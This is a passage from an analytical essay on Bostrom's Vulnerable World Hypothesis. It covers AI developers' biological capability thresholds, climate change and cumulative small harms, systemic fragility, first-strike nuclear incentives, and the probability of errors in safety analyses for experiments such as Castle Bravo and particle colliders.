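A large gain in ease need not produce an equal gain in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which LLMs multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If one success is enough and successes are rare, five times as many successes means nearly five times the risk. Under the log-uniform assumption,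 five times as many capable attackers, starting from 8,200, would raise the risk by only about 18 per cent. The forecasters' estimate falls between these two figures, perhaps because some outbreaks start with accidents that don't involve novices. Most outbreaks also fall far below the severity line.

### Developers' thresholds for biological capability

AI developers also have to decide when a model makes biological weapons too easy to obtain. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty",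 that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In July, it had also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

The difference between CB-1 and CB-2 resembles Bostrom's trade between ease and destructiveness. CB-1 concerns many people and existing weapons, while CB-2 concerns a small group and weapons that might be worse than any so far. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment describes the CB-2 user as a well-resourced team that would otherwise need extremely specialized expertise. Such a team is more capable than the five semi-skilled people in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, so a model could cross CB-2 without making that scenario possible.

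CB-1 has a similar gap in the other direction. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a fuller definition, in which the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. But it doesn't set a death toll for "catastrophic", and a weapon could kill thousands of people without killing close to 15 per cent of humanity. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and still rated the catastrophic risk in that category as "very low but not negligible", whereas a Type-1 vulnerability requires devastation to be extremely likely. The rating is low partly because it takes account of Anthropic's safeguards, such as automatic filters and limits on who can use the model, while the thresholds describe what the model can do.

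The CB-2 line is also hard to place. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's verdict rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance from the model, and found it lacking. These exercises depend on human judgment, and reasonable people can disagree. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* also reports that an earlier version of the line referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the newer wording sets a higher bar, so a model that fell between the two would be reclassified even if its capabilities stayed the same.

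Anthropic has moved some way from verdicts of this kind. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *RSP Evaluations*, from the same set of notes, says that this version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, each covering all its models.

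## Type-2b vulnerabilities and small harms that add up

People could also ruin their civilization without meaning to and without using a weapon. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people or firms have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization. Bostrom models this type on climate change, which would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive a car or cut down a few trees did so. It is a problem because almost everybody has motives for doing these things, such as money, status and convenience, whereas a Type-1 vulnerability needs only a few people with very unusual motives.

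Something similar may have happened on a small scale. Bostrom mentions the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde. According to the geographer Jared Diamond, both cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Archaeologists still dispute his account of Easter Island.

Of Bostrom's types, Type-2b seems to best answer the objection that harm comes in degrees, because a technology can be a black ball even if each use of it does very little harm. But those small harms must still add up to civilizational devastation, which the definition treats as a yes-or-no condition.

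Each person's total contribution can't be very small either. Reaching the 2026 severity line takes about 1.245 billion deaths, so if all 8.3 billion people took part, each would account for 0.15 of a death on average. If half of them took part, each would account for 0.3. "Slightly damaging" can therefore describe a single act, but not the total harm one person does over a lifetime. If half the population did the damaging thing every day for thirty years, each person would do it about 11,000 times, and each act would add only about one 36,500th of a death.

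### Worse global warming

Bostrom's main example is a world where the climate reacts much more strongly to greenhouse gases. Transient climate sensitivity measures how much the Earth's surface warms over the medium term after a change such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. If it had been several times larger, he writes, people would have faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Bostrom adds that global warming could have been worse in other ways. Fossil fuels could have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy could have been more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases could have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rose sharply. Bostrom thinks that for warming to threaten civilization, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the planet) may also have to fail.

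Climate sensitivity and fuel prices vary continuously, so we can imagine a long series of worlds, each slightly worse than the last, between the actual world and the one in this example. Bostrom doesn't say where in the series the vulnerability begins.

Bostrom concedes in a note that the example is far from reality. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, the air contained about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly ten times the present level. If the climate had been that sensitive, complex life would probably not have evolved as it did, and civilization would not have arisen.

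Bostrom's less far-fetched version uses chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic chemicals that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and are very potent greenhouse gases per kilogram. In it, industry finds CFCs useful on a far larger scale than it really did, and they have a dramatic but delayed effect on the climate. This version avoids the difficulty about evolution because CFCs hardly occur in nature, so the long history of life is no evidence that the climate could tolerate large amounts of them.

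Governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Bostrom says that efforts against global warming inspire much less confidence. Cost probably explains much of the difference. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, while most of the world's energy comes from fossil fuels.

The ozone case also shows that Type-2b incentives need not lead to disaster, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom's definition of Type-1 requires devastation to be "extremely likely", but his definition of Type-2b omits those words. Taken literally, the Type-2b definition might cover a world in which everybody has a reason to use a ruinous chemical but a treaty is almost certain to stop them. That would not be a vulnerability under the VWH, so the definition also needs the condition that devastation is extremely likely.

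### How small the incentive can be

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how small an incentive might lead people to devastate civilization. In the model, almost everybody can privately take an action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, but civilization is devastated if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it if X were zero, and more would as X grew. Bostrom thinks the value of X that would persuade half the population is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent, which is under $300 for somebody earning $30,000 a year.

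His evidence is that most people give very little to global charity, which he thinks is consistent with a value well below 1 per cent. He adds that this evidence could be misleading, because people may be willing to sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to contribute to something good.

The model supports the argument that making people more altruistic would not help much. Suppose people became twice as resistant, so that it took a saving of 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent to persuade half of them. This would prevent devastation only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. With a smaller saving, fewer than half would have taken part anyway, and with a larger one, more than half still would.

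The band from 1 to 2 per cent of income is narrow. If the saving follows a log-uniform distribution, which Bostrom assumes for Type-1 risks, and ranges from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, about 10 per cent of cases fall in this band.

A small X also makes the problem easier for governments to solve, because a tax slightly higher than X would remove the temptation. Threats should deter people who only want to save 1 per cent of their income, even though they don't deter the apocalyptic residual. Such a tax would also prevent enormous losses. If half the population takes part and world output falls by half, each participant destroys an average person's whole income every year to save about a hundredth of that amount.

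Bostrom accepts that preventing this kind of harm usually takes less surveillance than preventing harm from a Type-1 vulnerability. Emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, so a state can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. The greater difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules, since each would prefer to leave the cuts to others. He thinks the world may need a global institution that can compel every state to do its part.

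Bostrom also gives an example in which punishment afterwards would be too late. In "runaway mob", a mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join. Each new member makes refusing more dangerous for everyone else, so the harm could increase suddenly once the mob reached a certain size.

### Damage that rises smoothly

Bostrom's model covers the case where half the population takes part, but not the case where 49 per cent do. The damage reaches the severity line at one half, but there may be a tipping point there, with little damage below it, or the damage may grow steadily with participation. If 49 per cent took part, the result would be nearly harmless in the first case and terrible in the second.

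To compare them, suppose deaths are proportional to participation and reach 15 per cent of the population when half of it takes part. Alternatively, suppose deaths rise with the square of participation, so that each additional participant does more damage than the one before. The last column of the table again has a sharp tipping point, but we don't know exactly where it is. Our best guess is 50 per cent participation, with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

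| Share of people taking part | Deaths if proportional | Deaths if they rise with the square | Chance of devastation if the tipping point is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 billion | 0.80 billion | 2% |
| 49% | 1.22 billion | 1.20 billion | 42% |
| 51% | 1.27 billion | 1.30 billion | 58% |

With either kind of smooth damage, the outcome counts as devastation at 51 per cent but not at 40 or 49 per cent. In the proportional case, going from 40 to 49 per cent adds about 224 million deaths without changing the classification, while going from 49 to 51 per cent changes it with only 50 million more.

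If we don't know where the tipping point is, none of the three rows counts as a black ball. Even at 51 per cent participation, the chance of devastation is only 58 per cent, which is not "extremely likely". If "extremely likely" means at least 95 per cent, participation would have to reach about 58 per cent before the technology counted as a black ball. A sudden jump in damage therefore doesn't justify a yes-or-no classification unless we also know where the jump occurs.

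Smooth damage also weakens Bostrom's argument about altruism. Suppose the amount it takes to tempt a person follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1 per cent of income and about two thirds of people between 0.4 and 2.7 per cent. The next table shows what happens if that amount doubles for everybody and deaths are proportional to participation.

| Saving from the action | Participation before and after | Deaths before and after | Lives saved |
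|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of income | 41% → 18% | 1.03 → 0.45 billion | 580 million |
| 1.5% of income | 66% → 39% | 1.64 → 0.96 billion | 670 million |
| 3% of income | 86% → 66% | 2.15 → 1.64 billion | 510 million |
| 10% of income | 99% → 95% | 2.46 → 2.36 billion | 110 million |

The extra altruism changes the verdict only in the second row, as Bostrom's argument implies. But it also saves more than 500 million lives in the rows on either side, and about 100 million even when the temptation is ten times the original median. These numbers depend on how much people differ, and if everyone were nearly alike, most of the benefit would again fall inside the narrow band. Still, someone who considered only whether the line was crossed could reject a policy that saved half a billion people.

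### Actual climate change

Bostrom writes that actual warming is usually expected to make people worse off on balance, but that the warming in his counterfactual has far more potential to destroy civilization. In his urn metaphor, the technologies that cause actual warming are gray balls.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate policies with their targets every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The latest edition projects that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and more after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The projection falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their climate pledges and continue with similar efforts, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World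 On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

Bostrom cited typical forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C by 2100 if people took no significant action. He measured from 2000, when the world had already warmed somewhat, so the gap between those forecasts and the milder outlook under current policies is larger than the difference between the figures. That outlook has not improved in the last year. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. NDTV reports that the outlook worsened because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because researchers revised past emissions upwards.

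Global warming is the sum of very small contributions. Mail & Guardian reports that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Emissions at this level average 4.8 tonnes per person per year, enough to warm the planet by about 2.4 trillionths of a degree. At the same rate, warming would take roughly 680 years to rise from 1.4°C to the 15°C of "worse global warming". This estimate ignores feedbacks that could speed up the warming and limits on how much fuel there is to burn, but it gives a rough idea of how far the real case is from the imagined one.

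All the projections for 2100 fall far short of 15°C, so the scheme gives 2.1°C and 2.8°C the same color. But UNEP, quoted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says that going above 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk". Each additional fraction of a degree, and each additional year above 1.5°C, raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral reefs. Some of these systems may have tipping points, but nobody knows exactly where they are, so the risk we face rises gradually.

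The 1.5°C target is a line on a continuous scale, and UNEP now says the world will cross it. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that the task is now to limit the overshoot and bring temperatures back down by the end of the century. Even in the most favorable scenario, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C, and UNEP puts the chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100 at about 50 per cent. Policymakers who have missed their target can still use estimates of how far they will miss it, for how long, and how likely they are to recover.Putting climate change in the "gray" category does not give them those estimates.

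The projections are temperatures, and anyone classifying warming would have to convert them into deaths or lost output before comparing them with Bostrom's criteria. So none of this proves that actual warming is safely below the severity threshold.

### Whether a slow total is an event

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as a "destructive event". Although "event" sounds sudden, he presumably means that the combined outcome of slowly accumulating harm, such as pollution that builds up over generations, can count as one event. Otherwise the definition could exclude "worse global warming", the example he uses to define Type-2b.

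But deaths must fall within some limited period to count as one event. A technology that killed a million people a year, slightly fewer than die on the world's roads, would kill 1.245 billion people in 1,245 years. If those deaths made up one event, cars would be a black ball, and so would almost any moderately harmful technology that people used for long enough.

If we counted deaths over ten years, the period used in the economic criterion, a slow harm would have to cause about 125 million extra deaths a year, roughly twice as many as now occur from all causes. Over a century, 12.5 million a year would be enough. Anyone who calls a slow harm devastating should therefore state the period as well as the total.

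Small causes can also build up slowly and end in a sudden collapse, as in Bostrom's variant where temperatures shoot up after a long delay. This variant fits the word "event" much better than steady warming does. The delay also makes it more dangerous, because people see little damage while they still have time to stop.

### Collapse with no single technology to blame

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four types. Even without a black ball, white and gray balls might accumulate until the civilization that depends on them becomes so fragile that it collapses. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

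He starts with a system that needs every one of its components. If the components fail independently, and component i fails with probability Fᵢ, then:

Probability that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system of 10 components has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a system of 100 has a 63 per cent chance. In Manheim's example, a family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from neighbors. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and the failure of any of these can affect many farms at once.

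This calculation doesn't show that modern systems are bound to fail, because engineers can add backups. Manheim acknowledges that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way, since their designers planned for failures. He replies that engineers usually prepare for the faults they expect, so the systems remain vulnerable to others. His hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and he says that it fails if any of them is false:

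- In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technologies continue to favor efficiency over resilience.
- Economic growth doesn't produce such an abundance of resources that resilience becomes easy to afford.
- Fragility remains hard to detect, so that some failures come as a surprise.

A worldwide collapse also requires that people can't go back to simpler systems, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills. Failures have to be rare enough for people to build very complex systems before anything goes badly wrong. And the failures have to spread from one system to another or come from a shared weak point.

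Manheim has some evidence for shared weak points. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. This shows that hidden dependencies are common, but it is much weaker evidence that they are building towards a general collapse, since the car industry survived the loss of its pigment.

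The hypothesis also depends heavily on the phrase "continues indefinitely", because any constant risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain over an unlimited time. Its distinctive claim is that the annual risk rises as technology advances. Manheim gives reasons to expect this trend but does not measure it.

He argues that fragile worlds would be a subclass of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. The VWH refers to "a set of capabilities", so it could be true even if no single invention devastates civilization by default. The wording of the VWH supports this argument, provided that collapse really becomes extremely likely. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version in which collapse is not inevitable but may deserve as much concern as extinction, because rebuilding would be so difficult. That version could be true even if the VWH is false.

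Whether Type-2b covers the fragile world depends on why people let the fragility grow. Manheim's economic argument fits Type-2b well. A firm can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure does far greater damage to others, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for society. Each firm saves a little money by dropping a backup or choosing the cheapest supplier, and the combined result may be a disaster. Manheim compares this with Bostrom's climate example. The definition of Type-2b also refers to "some level of technology", so the vulnerability doesn't have to come from a single technology.

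Type-2b fits less well if nobody can see the fragility. Firms that agreed to act in everyone's interest would still build a dangerous system if they didn't know it was dangerous. That resembles a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a hidden risk leads to accidental devastation, but the definition of Type-0 refers to "some technology", and here the risk comes from the combination. The fragile world can therefore have features of both types.

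The harms also don't simply add up. Dropping one backup may do no damage for decades, and its effect then depends on how many other backups are missing. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) proposed that ever-smaller shocks would become enough to cause complete collapse, and described fragility as a collective action problem that leads to a sudden catastrophe. Manheim also pointed out that when small failures become rare, people have fewer occasions to find and repair weaknesses, so the eventual failure can be larger.

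When small harms add up, it is hard to decide what to call a black ball. If every component of a system is indispensable and has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system's chance of failure passes 95 per cent with the 299th component. Nobody would call that component a black ball, since it is exactly like the other 298 and removing any of them would have the same effect. We could call the whole set black, but an engineer still wouldn't know which component to change.

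Manheim advises investing more in technologies that promote resilience and considering how each new technology could affect the wider system if it failed. He agrees with Bostrom that restricting technological development and governing globally could plausibly reduce the risk. He thinks neither preventive policing nor narrowing the range of motives among people looking for dangerous technologies would help. But his economic argument implies that firms would build safer systems if they cared more about the damage to others when those systems fail, so changing motives in this way might help.

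## Type-2a and Type-0 vulnerabilities and harms that are only probable

The firms in Manheim's fragile world each do a little damage, but a government with a large nuclear arsenal could devastate civilization by itself. A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to civilizational devastation that nobody intended.

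Unlike a Type-1 vulnerability, neither Type-2a nor Type-0 requires anyone with unusual motives. Bostrom points out that a handful of leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such leaders would choose to do so. The danger comes when ordinary motives, such as fear of an enemy's attack, favor launching. His definition of Type-2a sets no minimum strength for these incentives and, like his definition of Type-2b, omits the words "extremely likely".

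### A safe first strike

Bostrom's main example of Type-2a is a version of the Cold War in which attacking first is safe. Many nuclear strategists believe that the real Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines helped most, since an attacker was unlikely to find and sink them all at once. Keeping bombers constantly in the air instead was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a silo-based missile force large enough to survive an attack was also large enough to threaten the other side with a first strike.

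In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so neither side can fire back before the enemy's missiles land. Whoever strikes first survives fairly well, or at least expects to. Each government might therefore attack just because it fears the other will.

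All of these conditions come in degrees. Suppose country A would lose 200 million people if country B attacked first. B can retaliate only with its 40 missile submarines, each of which could kill 5 million people in A. If A's leaders wait, they risk losing 200 million people, and the size of that risk depends on how likely they think B is to attack. If they strike, they lose 5 million people for each submarine they fail to find. The table is based on the assumption that A's leaders care only about deaths in their own country.

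| Submarines A can find | A's losses if it strikes first | Chance of an attack by B above which striking costs A less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 200 million | None |
| 20 of 40 | 100 million | 50% |
| 36 of 40 | 20 million | 10% |
| 39 of 40 | 5 million | 2.5% |

A's incentive to attack grows with every submarine it learns to track. B's leaders can do the same calculation, and the more A has to gain by striking, the more reason B has to strike first. At some point this mutual fear could turn a crisis into a war, but the table has no obvious line between a stable world and a vulnerable one.

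The real Cold War may have been closer to the bottom of the table than most people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that the United States could once identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten the deterrents of states with small arsenals.

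Governments might also attack for profit if new technology made land or raw materials much more valuable. Some scholars think conquest is far less profitable than it used to be, and that this has helped keep the peace.

A safe first strike would not necessarily cause civilizational devastation. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about a tenth of the world's population in the 1980s, so even killing everyone in both countries would have fallen short of the 15 per cent threshold. The war would also have had to cause famine elsewhere or halve world output for over a decade, which is quite possible. The safer a first strike is for the attacker, the less retaliation follows, so the changes that make a war more likely could also make it less destructive.

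### Surprising strangelets and the coordination test

Bostrom's clearest example of a Type-0 vulnerability is "surprising strangelets", an accident in a physics laboratory. Atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark. Strange matter would contain a third kind, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. In Bostrom's scenario, an experiment produces a small clump of strange matter, which turns the nuclei it meets into more strange matter until it has consumed the Earth. Bostrom says that, according to existing analysis, the chance of this is completely negligible, though the analysis could have a hidden flaw.

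In a note, Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. A Type-1 technology may need hundreds of malicious people or only one to cause a catastrophe, while a Type-0 technology needs none, because responsible people go ahead with it after ordinary scrutiny. The comparison holds for the number of malicious people but not for the remedies. Police who could stop every terrorist would have no reason to stop a physicist doing approved work, and a smaller apocalyptic residual would not reduce the Type-0 risk.

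Bostrom counts an accident as Type-0 only if it results from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. The vulnerability is Type-0 if the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. If they went ahead only because of rivalry, it is Type-2a.

Real decisions often involve both. Bostrom concedes that even the strangelet case may involve some failure of coordination, because countries compete for scientific prestige and the people who allocate research money may care more about satisfying curiosity and less about safety than the public that pays for the research.

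The test also leaves a gap. Suppose the world's governments know that an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and agree that the benefits justify the risk. They run the experiment, and the disaster happens. They didn't act out of rivalry, so the case isn't Type-2a, but they had estimated the risk correctly, so it isn't quite Type-0 either.

### Castle Bravo and "Castle Bravissimo"

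In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried that it might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945.

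Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists explained that, however hot the air became, it would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. But in the report's conclusion, which Bostrom quotes, the scientists called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

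Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But he seems to have been willing to run a small risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

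The designers of a later bomb badly underestimated its yield. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. This test, Castle Bravo, was the largest in American history, according to National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost double the top of the range.

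The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-6 made up just 40 per cent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7, which turned out to contribute even more energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the mistake as a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying theory but left out an important reaction. The range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in the model, but it could not allow for one that was missing. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

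Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere. In his "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, the danger is as easy to overlook as lithium-7's contribution was, and the Trinity test ends all life on Earth.

Bostrom says that a variant of this apparent Type-0 case fits Type-2a, with a harm that is only probable. In the variant, careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and finding out for certain would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have run the test to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

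Such a gamble could tempt a government that ignores the risk to foreigners. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody amounts to 23 million expected deaths. About 140 million of those people were Americans. A US government that considered only its own citizens would therefore count 1.4 million expected deaths and ignore the other 94 per cent. Bostrom calls risks that fall on other people "risk externalities".

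The fear that a rival will act anyway makes the risk seem even smaller. The atmosphere either can ignite or can't, so if Germany was going to test a similar bomb anyway, an American test would make any catastrophe come sooner but no more likely. If the Americans thought a German test was 80 per cent likely, they would see their own test as raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.8 to 1 per cent. A German government that reasoned the same way would also go ahead, even if both governments would have preferred to wait.

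Each side could also be wrong about the other. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that Hitler heard about the possibility of a runaway reaction and that this may have made him less enthusiastic about the bomb.

### How many 1 per cent gambles would satisfy the hypothesis

A single gamble with a 1 per cent chance of devastation is far from meeting the VWH's requirement that devastation be "extremely likely". The Type-2a definition can include this version of "Castle Bravissimo" only because it omits those words. One way to reconcile the definition with the VWH is to suppose that civilization keeps taking such gambles. The risks then combine like the independent failures in Manheim's model. If each gamble has a probability p of causing devastation, the probability that at least one of n gambles does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

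| Chance of devastation in each gamble | Gambles needed for a 50% chance overall | Gambles needed for a 95% chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 3 in a million | about 231,000 | about 1 million |

If civilization ran a 1 per cent risk of devastation once every ten years, the cumulative risk would reach 50 per cent after 690 years and 95 per cent after almost 3,000. Civilization might well leave the semi-anarchic default condition before then.

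The gambles must also be independent, and repeated nuclear tests would not be. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, and if each had carried a separate 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, we would almost certainly be dead. But the physicists in Bostrom's scenario are uncertain about a single fact, and the first test largely settles it for later bombs of the same kind. The total risk therefore stays close to 1 per cent however many such tests there are. If 300 gambles came in 30 groups of ten, with one unknown fact for each group, the total risk would be about 26 per cent.

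As with Manheim's fragile systems, the VWH could then be true even though no single technology was the black ball.

Alternatively, we could treat the 1 per cent as the physicists' uncertainty about the color of the ball, rather than as a measure of how harmful the technology is. If nuclear explosions ignite the atmosphere, the ball is as black as possible, and if they don't, it is the gray ball that humanity actually drew. This keeps the distinction between black and gray, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to run the test, because they can't see the ball's color in advance and have to rely on the probability.

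### When the safety analysis may be wrong

Bostrom simply stipulates the 1 per cent in his example. In practice, somebody has to estimate a hidden risk, and the analysis behind the estimate may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that when a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

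P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, the report's figure of one in a billion is P(X|A). The argument looks solid, so they put the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. They think catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and give it a chance of one in a thousand:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

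A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss an influential paper on strangelets whose argument has about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but the physicists who designed Castle Bravo made a serious error even though they knew the stakes were high.

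The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A mistake in a safety analysis doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and the experiment may be safe for some other reason. If we changed the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument in the example from one in a thousand to one in a million, the overall probability would fall to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what value to use.

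Admitting uncertainty about a moderate risk might lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion is already so close to zero that admitting uncertainty can raise it far more than it can lower it.

The formula is therefore most useful for deciding what to check. Once the calculated risk is very small, reducing it further achieves little, and it is better to look for independent arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, for doing this. Its first argument is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. Its second, based on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, is that even stable black holes would not consume the Earth within its natural lifetime.

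With the 2026 population, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody means about 8 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means about 8,300. Both chances are far below the probability line, so a Type-0 diagnosis would not distinguish between them.

### What collider risk assessments called acceptable

Deciding how small a risk must be to be acceptable is a separate problem, and Kent thinks physicists handled it badly when they assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999, two groups used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit on the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous strangelet. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars. One group calculated that the chance of a catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was less than 2 in 100 million,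 and called this a "safe and stringent" limit.

Kent multiplied that limit by the world population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thinks the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although that limit corresponds to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the group removed the description. On the most cautious assumptions, its revised calculations gave a limit of about 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

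These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. The group that revised its paper also thought theoretical arguments were enough to rule out the catastrophe. Kent leaves those arguments aside and objects only to treating the astronomical limits as enough reassurance on their own.

For comparison, Kent uses British rules for nuclear waste, which reject an annual risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a catastrophe that kills everybody gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years equals 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times higher. Counting future generations as well tightens Kent's standard to about 10⁻²² a year.

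Critics might object that this standard ignores the benefits of research. Kent partly agrees, but answers that benefits can at most justify a risk, not make it negligible. Some people involved in collider policy also discussed accepting an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent doesn't see why a natural danger would justify adding an avoidable one. I find his comparison of expected deaths more persuasive than his exact limits, since rules for nuclear waste may themselves be too strict.

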